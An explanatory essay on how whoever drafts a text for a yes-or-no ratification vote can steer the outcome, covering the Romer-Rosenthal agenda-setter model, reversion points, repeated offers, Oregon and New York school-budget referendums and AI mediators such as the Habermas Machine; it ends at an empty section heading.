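# Ratification votes, amendment rights and the power of whoever drafts a group statement

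## Group statements, drafters and ratification votes

A group statement is a text that several people adopt as their joint position. Examples include party platforms, committee reports, the resolutions of a neighbourhood association and the recommendations of a citizens' assembly. Some set out values that the members share, others a plan of action, and a few only list what the group accepts and what still divides it. Usually one person or a small body writes the text and the rest vote on it. If they can only accept or reject the finished text, the vote is a ratification vote.

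The right to reject a text gives the group some control over its writer, though less than one might expect. To pass the text, the writer only has to make enough voters prefer it to its defeat. Several quite different texts may meet that condition, and the writer chooses among them. Political economists have studied this power since the 1970s. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who writes a budget that local voters can pass or defeat but cannot change. They called the official the "agenda setter"; other scholars say "proposer". A plainer word for whoever writes the text that goes to the vote is "drafter".

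### Drafters and conveners

The drafter may be a committee chair, a secretariat, a panel of experts, a body of citizens or an AI system. There is usually also a convener, which organises the process, instructs the drafter and decides what happens to the result. One body can do both jobs, as when a chair calls the meeting and also writes the resolution. The distinction is still useful because either role can bias the text, and correcting the bias from one may not correct the bias from the other. For example, replacing a partisan chair does not widen a remit that rules out half the options.

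In British Columbia, different bodies held the two roles. In 2003–2004 the provincial government convened a Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform to study how votes turn into seats and decide whether the province needed another system. The assembly, 160 citizens whom staff drew by lot, would draft any proposal for change, which would go straight to a binding referendum. Lang (2007), in *But Is It for Real?*, followed the assembly for eighteen months and found very little interference from politicians; the premier had reportedly told his party's legislators to stay away. The assembly's recommendation supports her finding. Several expert panels had treated a mixed-member proportional system (local seats topped up from party lists) as the natural reform for Canada, but the assembly recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank individual candidates. Many politicians disliked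 the choice.

The government that convened the process still influenced it by framing the question, and an all-party committee of the legislature approved the senior staff. The staff also had influence, since two political scientists wrote and taught the members' course on electoral systems, and the chair was largely responsible for judging what counted as consensus.

A drafter of the secretariat type can also be entirely software. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes an experiment in which several AI debaters each write three or four articles of a constitution. Another AI agent, the Secretary, pools and anonymises the articles, collects the debaters' reactions, and maps where they agree and conflict. It then writes the constitution from that map and the debaters' closing arguments, without the original proposals. The researchers, who are the convener here, instructed the Secretary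 to compress everything into two to four articles of three to five points each. This limit forces the Secretary to leave things out, and the Secretary chooses what to omit.

### How AI systems came to write group statements

On the first tools for large online deliberations, such as Polis and Remesh, participants submit short statements and react to one another's, mostly by voting. Software then groups people who vote alike and identifies points of agreement and division, but it does not write a group statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method makes little use of the reasons people give in their own words. Language models can process those words and produce new text from them. In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a model to find agreement among people with diverse preferences. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler,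 Bakker and colleagues published the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that turns members' written opinions into candidate group statements and selects among them by simulated vote. The main attraction of AI mediators is scale. According to the survey of earlier work in *Habermolt* (2026), no human facilitator could match a system that draws on hundreds or thousands of opinions. Proposals for using AI mediators have spread as a result. *Agora* (2026) cites McKinney's list of eleven possible applications of AI in citizens' assemblies, from helping to set the agenda to writing the consensus statement.

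A convener's instructions shape a group statement more deeply when the mediator is an AI. A human secretary interprets a brief and may quietly resist it. With a language model, somebody chooses the training data, the training target and the method for combining individual opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's argument that each of these choices carries a particular idea of what deliberation should accomplish. Aiming for consensus is one such choice. The same paper cites Volpe's objection that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the Habermas Machine is named, never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the machine, leave open who should train and deploy such a system. Saying that an AI drafter "prefers" some text is therefore shorthand for the direction in which its training and instructions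 push its drafts. The shorthand is enough here because voters face the same problem whether a superintendent's ambition or somebody's choice of training data slants the text.

### The median participant

Measuring how far a drafter has moved the outcome requires a reference point. The usual one comes from a result about majority voting that Howard Bowen and Duncan Black reached in the 1940s, using a simple model.

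Suppose a group has to choose a single quantity, such as a budget or the age at which children may leave school. The options then lie on a line, and each member has a preferred position on it, called an ideal point. A member's preferences are single-peaked if options become less attractive the further they lie from that point in either direction. Most people's preferences about a speed limit are probably single-peaked. A parent's preferences about school budgets have two peaks if she wants either lavish state schools or very cheap ones, because at a middling budget she would pay for a private school anyway.

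When an odd number of members are ordered by their preferred positions, the one in the middle is the median participant. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median participant's preferred position beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. The median participant and every member to the right prefer the median position to any option on its left, because that option lies further from their own positions in the same direction. Together they number (*n* + 1)/2 out of *n*, which is a majority. The same argument applies in reverse to options on the right. With an even number of members there are two middle positions, which can tie, and Vlek (2009) notes in *Duncan Black* that the chair must then decide.

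Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, explains that Black's result requires single-peaked preferences, pairwise votes and an open agenda, on which anyone can propose any option at any time. The median position wins because someone, if only the median participant, will eventually propose it. Black's theory did not cover where proposals come from. "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions", he wrote in 1948 (quoted in the forum comment *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*). Romer and Rosenthal did consider this, and pointed out that when a single drafter controls what goes to the vote, the median voter cannot wait for someone to offer the median position.

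Single-peakedness is also a strong assumption. Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single peakedness*, count how many rankings of the options fit a given line. With three options, four of the six possible rankings do; with seven, about one in a hundred do. They conclude that there are almost no political situations in which everybody's preferences are single-peaked over all the alternatives, although they accept that a clear majority winner exists when almost everybody's are. The restriction to a single line is a more serious limit. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the median result does not carry over to choices that differ in more than one dimension. Versions of a group statement with clauses on tax, schools and policing can differ in at least three, so there may be no unbeaten option. The line is still the best place to see how drafting power works, and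 the easiest place to compare several of the rules meant to curb it.

### Five members and a drafter

In a hypothetical group of five, the members most prefer the positions 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, which might represent how strict a rule should be. The drafter prefers 90, a stricter text than any member wants. Given two options, each member votes for the one nearer their own position, or for the drafter's text if both are equally near.

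The median participant is the member at 50. Votes between 50 and some rivals go as follows.

| Rival text | Members who vote for 50 | Members who vote for the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50, 65, 80 | 20, 35 | 50 wins, 3–2 |
| 40 | 50, 65, 80 | 20, 35 | 50 wins, 3–2 |
| 60 | 20, 35, 50 | 65, 80 | 50 wins, 3–2 |
| 70 | 20, 35, 50 | 65, 80 | 50 wins, 3–2 |
| 90 | 20, 35, 50, 65 | 80 | 50 wins, 4–1 |

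The drafter's advantage is the distance between the text the group adopts and the text that would beat every other text in a majority vote, which in this group is 50. If the group adopts 60, the advantage is 10; if it adopts the drafter's own favourite, the advantage is 40. A drafter who writes 50, out of fairness or because no other text would pass, has an advantage of zero. As the table shows, 60 loses to 50, so the drafter would rather put 60 to the vote by itself, when nobody can vote for 50.

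The distance measures how far a text departs from what open majority voting would produce, not how far it departs from the best or fairest text. If the member at 80 became an extremist at 100, the median would stay at 50, because it depends on the order of the members and not on how strongly they feel. According to the abstract of *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, Bowen showed that majority voting leads to an efficient amount of a public good if voters pay equal shares of the tax and their valuations are spread symmetrically. The five members' original positions are spread symmetrically, so their average is also 50. Real groups are often lopsided, and a drafter who moves the text away from the median may then sometimes move it towards the average. That is a fair point in defence of expert drafting, but it does not show that a drafter with a free hand will stop at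 the average.

### What a yes means

A participant who votes to ratify a text may mean that she wants that text, that she prefers it to whatever takes effect if it fails, or that she trusts the process but has no firm view of the text.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a voter approves any proposal that is at least as good for him as the fall-back. Voters might also approve a proposal because they trust the people who drafted it. *Deliberation, information, and trust* (Cutler, Johnston and colleagues, 2009) starts from the fact that many political choices demand more effort than ordinary voters can give them. Voters therefore have a reason to delegate, but delegates tend to pursue their own objectives. Citizens drawn by lot, who have studied a question at length and in the open, might deserve trust where politicians do not. Tessler and colleagues look for something similar in AI mediation,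 a "meta-consensus" in which participants accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they do not fully agree with its content.

British Columbia's referendum of May 2005 asked voters a one-sentence yes-or-no question about adopting the single transferable vote. Advance polls suggested that only a third of the population had heard of the assembly or the referendum. The yes side took 57.3%. Some of those voters presumably liked the single transferable vote. Others may have been tired of the old system, which in 1996 had given a majority of seats to the party that lost the popular vote, and others may have trusted the judgement of the 160 fellow citizens in the assembly. Nobody can tell from the tally how many voters had each of these three reasons.

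A ratification vote shows for certain only that those who freely voted yes chose the text over its rejection, whatever their reasons. In the five-member group, if 60 passes with the votes of the members at 50, 65 and 80, the member at 65 gets nearly what she wanted, while the member at 50 merely finds 60 no worse than the fall-back and would have voted against it if 50 had been on offer. The same caution applies to AI mediators. Tessler and colleagues describe their outputs as proposals, which the human participants can criticise and then approve or reject. A high approval rate is good evidence that people prefer the statement to none, but much weaker evidence that it takes the position the group would have chosen.

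### Rules that change the drafter's position

Conveners have a handful of rules to choose from.

- In a yes-or-no vote under a closed rule, participants take the text as it stands or reject it.
- Under an open rule, participants may propose amendments before the final vote.
- A threshold sets the share of yes votes that a text needs in order to pass.
- In a clause-by-clause vote, the group decides on each clause separately, where otherwise it would vote once on the whole package.
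- When there are competing drafts, the group chooses from a slate, which is a set of candidate texts.
- When there are several drafters, the convener divides the writing among them, rotates it or assigns it by lot.

Most real procedures combine two or more of these. In British Columbia, voters could not amend the text, which needed 60% to pass and fell 2.7 points short. The AI debaters in *Can AI agents make law?* vote on every point of the constitution, but one Secretary writes all of it. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated lawmakers rate competing statements on each bill and the one with the highest average rating wins, but a single AI mediator writes all of them.

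## The reversion point and the cost of voting no

The reversion point is whatever takes effect if voters reject a proposal. When British Columbia's referendum fell short of the required 60%, for example, the province kept its old electoral system. Romer and Rosenthal built their model around the reversion point, which they called the status quo or fall-back position. The worse it is for a voter, the more the drafter can ask of her without losing her vote.

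### The model, step by step

The model starts with a single voter whose preferences about the budget are single-peaked. Her acceptance set is all the budgets she would vote for over the reversion point. In the five-member group, members care only about a text's distance from their own position. With a reversion at 20, the member at 50 is 30 points from it, so she accepts any text within 30 points of her position, from 20 to 80.

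The drafter wants the largest budget it can get and knows every voter's preferences, so it proposes the largest budget that lies in the acceptance sets of at least half the voters. Romer and Rosenthal did not think such a drafter had to be selfish, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools. If the drafter is instead the group with the highest demand, it has a favourite budget and proposes that even when it could pass a larger one. The drafter at 90 is of this kind.

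The next table applies the procedure to the five members, three of whom must vote yes.

| Reversion | Member at 20 accepts | Member at 35 accepts | Member at 50 accepts | Member at 65 accepts | Member at 80 accepts | Drafter obtains | Drafter's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–40 | 0–70 | 0–100 | 0–100 | 0–100 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | only 20 | 20–50 | 20–80 | 20–100 | 20–100 | 80 | 30 |
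| 40 | 0–40 | 30–40 | 40–60 | 40–90 | 40–100 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 0–50 | 20–50 | only 50 | 50–80 | 50–100 | 50 | 0 |

In these four cases the member at 50 is the pivotal participant, because the members at 65 and 80 accept any text above the reversion that she accepts. She accepts any text that is no farther from 50 than the reversion is. So if the reversion is at *r*, the drafter can pass a text at 100 − *r*, and each point the reversion falls lets the drafter move the text one point higher. This stops once the reversion falls to 10, because the drafter can then pass its favourite text, at 90.

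Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that, when preferences are single-peaked, lowering the fall-back never shrinks the largest budget that can pass. Suppose a voter prefers a budget of 60 to a fall-back of 40. Her ideal budget must be above 40, so a fall-back of 20 would be worse for her, and she would vote for 60 against that as well. Lowering the fall-back therefore never loses votes for a larger budget.

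If the reversion is above the median, at 60 for example, no majority will vote for anything higher and the drafter will not offer anything lower. The group therefore stays at 60, even though the members at 20, 35 and 50 would all vote for 50. So for any reversion between 10 and 90, the result is the same distance from the median as the reversion, on the drafter's side.

The pivotal participant need not be the median one when the fall-back is something other than a point on the line. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department asks three voters to pay for a new bridge. Building it would destroy the old bridge, which is the fall-back if they vote no. As the assumed condition of the old bridge improves, the voter whose approval decides the size of the new one changes from the second to the first, then to the third, back to the second and finally to the first again. Under standard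 cost-benefit analysis, the best new bridge would be the same whatever the state of the old one, provided the project was worth doing at all. But the worse the old bridge is, the larger the new one the department gets. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one that all of them find too expensive.

### Why voters can gain from giving up part of their veto

Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that a large majority of voters may be better off when the drafter can impose some tax without their approval than when it needs approval for all taxes, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If all taxes need approval, a no vote means zero taxes but also zero spending, so the drafter can confront voters with the prospect of having no schools.

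If the five members must approve every text and get 0 when they reject one, they end up with 90. If a rule instead puts 40 into effect without a vote, and the drafter needs approval only to go further, the drafter can get no more than 60. The members at 20, 35, 50 and 65 are all closer to 60 than to 90, so only the member at 80 is worse off.

The gain depends on the 40 taking effect after a defeat. A drafter who is only permitted to adopt 40 might threaten to adopt nothing, and if the members believed the threat, the outcome would return to 90. They have some reason to doubt it, since the drafter prefers 40 to 0, but an automatic rule removes the threat altogether. Oregon, which Romer and Rosenthal chose as a possible test of the model, has roughly this kind of rule for school budgets.

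### Five premises

The argument that a drafter can take the group to the edge of the pivotal participant's acceptance set rests on five premises:

- One drafter alone decides which text goes to the vote.
- The drafter knows what each participant would accept.
- It makes a single, final offer.
- The reversion is bad for most participants, and nobody can move it.
- Participants vote only according to which outcome they prefer.

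Few real procedures satisfy all five. What happens when one of them fails depends a good deal on which.

If somebody else can propose a rival text, the drafter's 90 may fail even with a reversion at 0, because it loses to a text at 55 by four votes to one. Garrett and McCubbins (2008), in *When Voters Make Laws*, note that the research in which direct democracy gives the median voter what she wants relies on several agenda setters with competing proposals. The American local bond measures they studied typically have only one, such as a school board. But Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, found in experiments with three-person committees that simply duplicating the proposing body did not make the results more efficient. The results depended on how many agenda setters there were and how much they communicated with committee members. Voter initiatives, which let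 citizens put their own proposals on the ballot, also create competition. *Political resource allocation* models them and concludes that they always help voters when their representatives are faithful agents, but that otherwise their effect depends partly on how uncertain the voters' preferences are.

A drafter who is unsure of the participants' preferences can overreach. Suppose the reversion is 20 and the drafter proposes 80, but the median participant is at 48. She prefers 20 to anything above 76, so the text fails and the outcome is 20. A prudent drafter leaves a margin for such errors, which benefits the participants. An AI drafter that predicts votes well needs a smaller margin.

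Uncertainty on the participants' side can have the opposite effect. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that voters know for certain what each budget would do for them. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) studies a proposer who can arrange for the other side to learn something about the options. Even a simple test with two possible results makes the power to propose strictly more valuable when the two sides' interests are far enough apart. An AI mediator that briefs the participants and drafts their statement has both the power to inform and the power to propose.

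Participants in laboratory experiments have been less compliant than the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, gave one participant a monopoly over proposals and found that the monopolist could bargain with the voting body but could not impose its favourite among the options that beat the status quo. So a group offered the bare minimum may hold out for more. But the drafter gains if some participants vote yes because they trust the process, since it can then pass texts outside their acceptance sets. It also gains if its opponents stay away. Garrett and McCubbins describe how officials can time a bond vote for an election in which turnout suits them. In the five-member group with a reversion at 40, the drafter gets 60 when everybody votes. If the members at 20 and 35 stay at home, two votes are enough, and 90 passes with the votes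 of the members at 65 and 80.

### When a no leads to another offer

Many drafters try again after a defeat. Garrett and McCubbins describe a hospital district in San Diego County that asked voters in June 2006 to approve up to $596 million in bonds and lost. A similar measure later that year also failed, with about 65% voting yes when two-thirds was required. The district then considered redrawing its boundaries to take in residents more likely to vote yes.

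Repeated offers could help or hurt the drafter. Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a monopolist who sells a durable good cannot charge more than it costs to make, because patient buyers wait for the next price cut. Participants who expect a milder draft could likewise keep voting no until they get one. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) shows why this argument only partly applies to policies.

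His reasoning is easiest to follow with one voter, a reversion at 0 and a drafter who always wants more. The drafter does not know whether the voter's ideal point is 15 or 50. A voter at 15 accepts up to 30, and a voter at 50 accepts up to 100. With a single offer, the drafter can propose 30, which either voter accepts, or 100, which fails if the voter is at 15. If the drafter can instead revise its offer after each rejection, with almost no delay, the voter at 50 knows that the offers will eventually fall to 30. She likes 30 and 70 equally, since both are 20 points from her ideal, so she may as well accept 70 at once. The drafter then gets 70 from a voter at 50 and 30 from a voter at 15. On average this beats the best single offer as long as the chance that the voter is at 50 is below one half.

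If the drafter doesn't know whether the voter's ideal point is 30 or 50, the offers will eventually fall to 60. A voter at 50 prefers 60 to anything higher, so she waits for it, and the drafter gets 60 from either voter, as Coase predicted. A drafter who was more than 60% sure of facing the voter at 50 would have done better to make a single offer of 100 and refuse to lower it.

These are the best results open to a drafter whose offers come down over time. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) find that when both sides are patient, the same game also has equilibria in which the voter's private information removes most of the proposer's power. In others, the proposer does as well as if it could commit itself in advance, by first making an offer that only the voters with little to gain accept and then asking more of the rest. Evdokimov finds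 that a drafter facing a committee can sometimes get everything it could have had with full knowledge of the members' preferences, when at least two members must agree and all have equally precise information.

Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, extend the 1978 model to exactly two proposals and find that the drafter never does worse than with one. Evdokimov's drafter sometimes does worse, probably because that drafter has to go on until something passes, whereas a last round restores part of the threat. Rosenthal and Zame add that the voters may also gain from the second proposal, because their interests and the drafter's are not directly opposed, and both lose when a text fails that a small change would have saved. Chen (2023), in *Sequential agenda setting with strategic and informative voting*, shows that the first vote can also carry information,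 with any number of voters and any threshold.

### When the reversion moves

In all of these models the original reversion stays in place until a proposal passes, and then the process ends. In many meetings, a text that passes instead becomes the new default, which the next proposal has to beat. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a drafter who makes proposals under this second rule for a known number of rounds. Its example has four options, w, x, y and z, and only three voters, who rank them as follows.

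| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z, and there are three rounds. In the last round the drafter proposes its favourite among the options that beat the current default, so a default of z leads to y, y to x, and x to w. Voters who look ahead can work out that, with two rounds left, a default of z leads to x and a default of y leads to w. In the first round the drafter proposes y. If it passes, the final outcome will be w, and if it fails, x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote yes, and two rounds later the group adopts w.

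All three voters would rather have kept z, but if they had voted no in the first round, the drafter would then have moved them from z to x. This strategy works only when majority preferences run in a circle. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues show that circles of the required kind almost always exist when proposals can differ in three or more dimensions, and typically do not exist in one. In the five-member group, where proposals lie on a single line, extra rounds gain the drafter nothing. From a reversion point of 20, the drafter can get 80 approved, but no majority will then vote to move to 90.

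### What a rejected statement leaves behind

The law usually determines what happens if a budget referendum fails. What happens after a group votes down a statement varies, and often nobody has announced it.

The simplest reversion is silence, where the group publishes nothing. In *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, a model of how issues get onto an agenda, each member would rather win a vote on an issue than leave it undecided, and would rather leave it undecided than lose. Silence is therefore not a point on the line, and some members may mind it more than others. If all five members find silence as bad as a text some fixed distance from their own position, the results are as follows.

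| Silence is as bad as a text this far away | Highest text with three yes votes | Drafter's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none; the group stays silent | – |
| 15 | 65 | 15 |
| 20 | 70 | 20 |
| 30 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 90 | 40 |

Members who hardly mind silence cannot agree on any text, not even one at 50. The more they want to make a joint statement, the further the drafter can move the text from their own positions, so a strong wish for unity makes a group easy for the drafter to exploit.

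The reversion point could also be an earlier draft, such as the one the Habermas Machine's procedure produces. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, members criticise the statement that wins the first ranking, and the AI then writes revised statements for another ranking. A convener could put a revised statement to a ratification vote and let the first winner stand if members reject the revision. Because the first winner has already done well with the group, members would lose less by voting no than if rejection left them with no statement.

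If a joint text fails, committees often publish a majority report instead, with or without a dissent. The outcome then depends on which majority would write that report. If the members at 20, 35 and 50 would publish a report at 35, the drafter of the joint text can get the member at 50 to accept 65. If the members at 50, 65 and 80 would publish one at 65, the drafter does not need a joint text, because no majority would accept anything higher and the lower half cannot force anything lower.

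The fall-back may also be a summary that the convener publishes anyway. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the law fixes the fall-back and the drafter cannot control it. A convener often has complete control over it, and if it also writes or commissions the text, the vote may protect nobody. Suppose participants know that a rejected text at 90 will reappear, word for word, as "the organisers' summary of the discussion". Voting yes and voting no then lead to the same result, so all five members are indifferent, and since ties count as yes, the text passes unanimously.

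A cruder method is to leave the reversion vague, since participants vote on what they think will happen if the vote fails. A convener who would publish a text at 40 after a no vote could get 60 approved by saying so. If the convener instead lets the group believe that a no vote will end the whole project, the convener can get 90 approved.

This matters only if the drafter has a reason to depart from what the group wants. According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, the Habermas Machine generates its statements to maximise group approval ratings. If each member's approval fell in proportion to a statement's distance from their position, a drafter that actually maximised average approval would write 50 whatever the reversion point. Another convener could give the same system a different goal, and a good reversion point would then limit the damage.

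### Does it cost anything to reject a mere statement?

One might object that none of this applies to statements, because a group without a statement is where it was before, whereas a town without a school budget has to close its schools. Members who dislike the text would then lose nothing by voting no.

A reading group that cannot agree on a joint letter loses little, so its drafter has almost no power, as the first row of the table on silence shows. But most groups that hold a ratification vote have a reason to want a text. If a citizens' assembly with a mandate to advise a council submits nothing, the council decides without it. For the assembly's members, the reversion point is whatever the council would have done anyway, which may be far from what any of them wants.

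Effort matters too, but less than people feel it does, because the weekends members have already spent are gone whichever way they vote. Voting no means spending time on another round, or losing the chance to bring the same people together again. A member swayed by the weekends already spent accepts texts she should refuse, which benefits the drafter.

Deadlines make voting no riskier. If a convener presents the final text on the last afternoon, there is no time to revise it, and a group that rejects it ends up with no statement. In the repeated-vote model of Ali and colleagues, a drafter does better with a moderate number of rounds than with a single round or an endless process, in which constant reconsideration would severely limit its power. They conclude that a strategic drafter whose process has no natural deadline benefits from inventing excuses for one. Participants should therefore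 ask who set the deadline and whether it could be moved.

### Choosing the reversion as a safeguard

If the drafter's power comes from a bad reversion point, improving that point should take the power away. Romer and Rosenthal applied this argument to a bill that the United States Congress was considering in the 1970s, which aimed to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. They warned that where most legislators would never let a programme's budget go to zero, a zero reversion would help the agency that wrote the proposal, and that a non-zero reversion would control spending better.

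A convener of group statements can follow the same advice more easily than a legislature because it doesn't have to change any law. Before drafting starts, it can announce what will happen if the group votes no, and choose an outcome most participants could accept, such as last year's statement, the draft the group ranked first, or a plain record of the positions and how many members hold each.

It is hard to know where the median is. In the five-member example, a reversion 10 points from the median in either direction leaves the result 10 points off. That is still far better than 40, so a rough guess is worth making. The convener should also keep the drafter from choosing the reversion, because whoever chooses it has most of the power that the drafter used to have. The group's own ranking of earlier drafts is safer in this respect than the convener's judgement, though the drafter also wrote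 those drafts and may have slanted them all the same way.

A comfortable reversion can prevent the group from adopting a new text. With the reversion at 50, nothing the drafter at 90 could offer would pass, so the group keeps the fall-back. This does no harm if the fall-back is a decent text. If it is a bare record of disagreement, the group may miss a joint statement that most of its members would have preferred, because the only body allowed to write one had no interest in it. Romer and Rosenthal saw some merit in powerful drafters for a related reason. In their bridge example, open majority voting often cycles among the options without reaching a decision once the old bridge is one of them, while a single agenda setter always produces a decision.

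## How far proposers use this power in practice

School budgets in the United States come close to the situation that Romer and Rosenthal modelled, because in many states local voters vote on the school board's proposed budget in a referendum. Proposals and vote counts are public records, so researchers can check whether boards with a stronger threat ask for more.

### Oregon's closure threat

Until 1987 an Oregon school district needed its voters' approval to spend more than a fixed amount, called the reversion point. This amount came partly from the state constitution and partly from outside grants, and it varied widely between districts. In Portland it was so high that the board usually ran the schools on it without holding a vote. In many other places it was too low to keep the schools open, and some districts closed their schools for several months after voters refused the budget.

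In the early 1980s Romer, Rosenthal and Radu Filimon compared districts across this range. According to Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, districts where a no vote threatened to close the schools spent about 15% more per student than districts whose reversion was just large enough to keep them open. Districts that held no vote spent over 99% of their reversion. The median voter in at least some of these districts presumably wanted to spend less, so boards trying to please that voter would not all have spent so close to the limit.

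The 15% is the effect of the closure threat alone. The drafter's full advantage may be larger, since boards just above the line may also have spent more than the median voter wanted. The estimate is also imprecise. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) put the jump at 14% among 111 Oregon districts that voted in 1971, but the standard error leaves anything from about 4% to 25% plausible. They estimated that the threat began when the reversion fell below $211 per student, when boards were proposing to spend $957 on average.

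Above that line, districts with a 10% higher reversion proposed budgets almost 2% higher, the opposite of the five-member example, where a lower reversion lets the drafter ask for more. Romer and Rosenthal had already shown that the effect could go either way when turnout is uncertain, so this does not refute them. Still, the Oregon data are much better evidence that a disastrous fall-back gives the drafter leverage than that every small worsening of the fall-back adds to it.

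A proposer's power depends on what voters believe will happen if they reject the proposal. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved as if their district received no state aid, although it averaged $229 per student, enough by itself to keep nearly every district above the funding level at which schools would close. Many voters therefore feared closure even where the actual funding was enough to prevent it. Boards could also add the aid to what voters approved without cutting local taxes, which raised spending by roughly 30%. This practice may not have lasted. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. These districts still relied on low reversions and implicit threats of closure to get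 more spending than the median voter wanted.

### The safety net of 1987

Comparisons between districts leave some doubt, because a district with a low reversion may differ from its neighbours in other ways. Oregon later changed the reversion itself. In May 1987, 55.5% of voters approved a constitutional amendment, known as the safety net, that let a district whose levy had failed collect as much as it had the year before, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*.

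Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used this reform to test the model again. Before 1987 the reversion was often zero or very low, and from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that the safety net "sharply limited" the board's ability to use the reversion as a threat to win approval for large budgets. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the reversion point, because the law changed what a no vote meant while the state and its school boards stayed the same. However, other things in Oregon also changed in those years.

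In the five-member group, a safety net that sets the reversion at last year's text ends the drafter's threat but preserves what the drafter has already gained from it. Suppose the drafter at 90 has used a reversion of 0 to pass 90, and the group then adopts the net. The reversion is now 90, and the group stays there because the drafter has nothing to gain from a new text. Oregon's net was set in dollars, however, so inflation reduced its real value each year. If the reversion in the example falls from 90 to 85 and then to 80, the outcome falls with it until it reaches the median.

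Districts that stayed in the safety net did end up worse off. By May 1989 it held 48 districts, according to *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989). The Josephine County Unit district, with 5,600 students, had $800,000 less than two years earlier. It had laid off 65 employees, had no music, art or physical education teachers, and for a time ran no school buses. State officials placed it and seven other districts in a new category called "All Options Exhausted".

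The legislature then proposed a more generous fall-back. About 100 of Oregon's 303 districts had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for money every year. Measure 1 would have given them an up-to-date tax base that could grow by up to 6% a year without a vote. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*, 41% of voters said yes. Romer and Rosenthal had argued that voters can gain from letting officials impose some tax without approval. Oregon's voters had accepted such an arrangement with a frozen tax, but they rejected this one, which let the tax rise. Their choice is reasonable on the five-member scale, because a fall-back above the median is as bad for the median voter as one equally far below.

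### Large and small districts in New York

New York's rules gave boards a much weaker threat. A school district outside the cities had to hold at least one budget vote a year. If voters rejected the budget, the board could adopt a "contingency" budget that covered salaries and other ordinary expenses, though it might have to drop things like matches against other schools. Romer and colleagues studied 544 of these districts in the school year 1975–76. They could not measure the reversion, because nobody knows what the contingency budget would have been in a district that never used one, so they looked for signs of the drafter's ambition in the vote counts.

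A drafter who goes to the edge of what a majority will accept should win or lose narrowly everywhere, while one who proposes what the median voter wants should often win easily. In the five-member group with a reversion at 20, the text at 80 passes by three votes to two, and a text at 50 would pass by four to one. The New York votes split this way by size.

| Students in the district | Districts | Average yes share, first vote | Lost the first vote | Average yes share, second vote |
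|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 75 (21%) | 51.4% |
| 3,000–6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 34 (31%) | 50.8% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 33 (46%) | 48.1% |

Small districts mostly proposed budgets their voters liked, while large districts proposed budgets that divided voters about evenly, as boards trying to maximise their budgets would. Romer and colleagues estimated that a district with 10,000 students would spend 9.6% more per student than an otherwise similar one with 1,000.

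Another possible explanation for the narrow votes is that people in large districts disagree more, so even a board that proposes the median budget gets a smaller majority. Romer and colleagues let district size act through the board's ambition, disagreement among voters and the cost of running schools. They could not fully separate the three effects statistically, but concluded that disagreement was the main one. The narrower votes in larger districts are therefore weaker evidence of ambitious boards than they first appear. However, disagreement alone would bring the average vote down to 50% only if the fall-back budget were also very close to the median.

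The second votes are harder to attribute to boards misjudging what voters wanted. A board that had tried to propose the median voter's preferred budget and misjudged it should have learned from its defeat and proposed something popular. But in districts of every size, the second proposal got about half the vote. Romer and colleagues described these boards as playing "hardball".

Districts that ended on contingency budgets did not spend noticeably less than the others, because the fall-back was often near the median. In the five-member group, the drafter can pass 55 if the fall-back is 45. If the fall-back is 55 and the group rejects the proposal, it also spends 55. The rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the drafter is modest or the voters are in control.

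New York's school boards now rarely lose budget votes. State records in Evdokimov's (2022) *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* show that voters rejected 0.7% to 2.4% of first proposals each year from 2015 to 2019, compared with 26% in the 1975–76 sample. The fall-back is now stricter, since a district that loses twice cannot increase its spending at all. Boards may be asking for less than they did, or voters may be accepting more, but which of these happened can't be inferred from the rejection rate alone.

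### Asking again after a defeat

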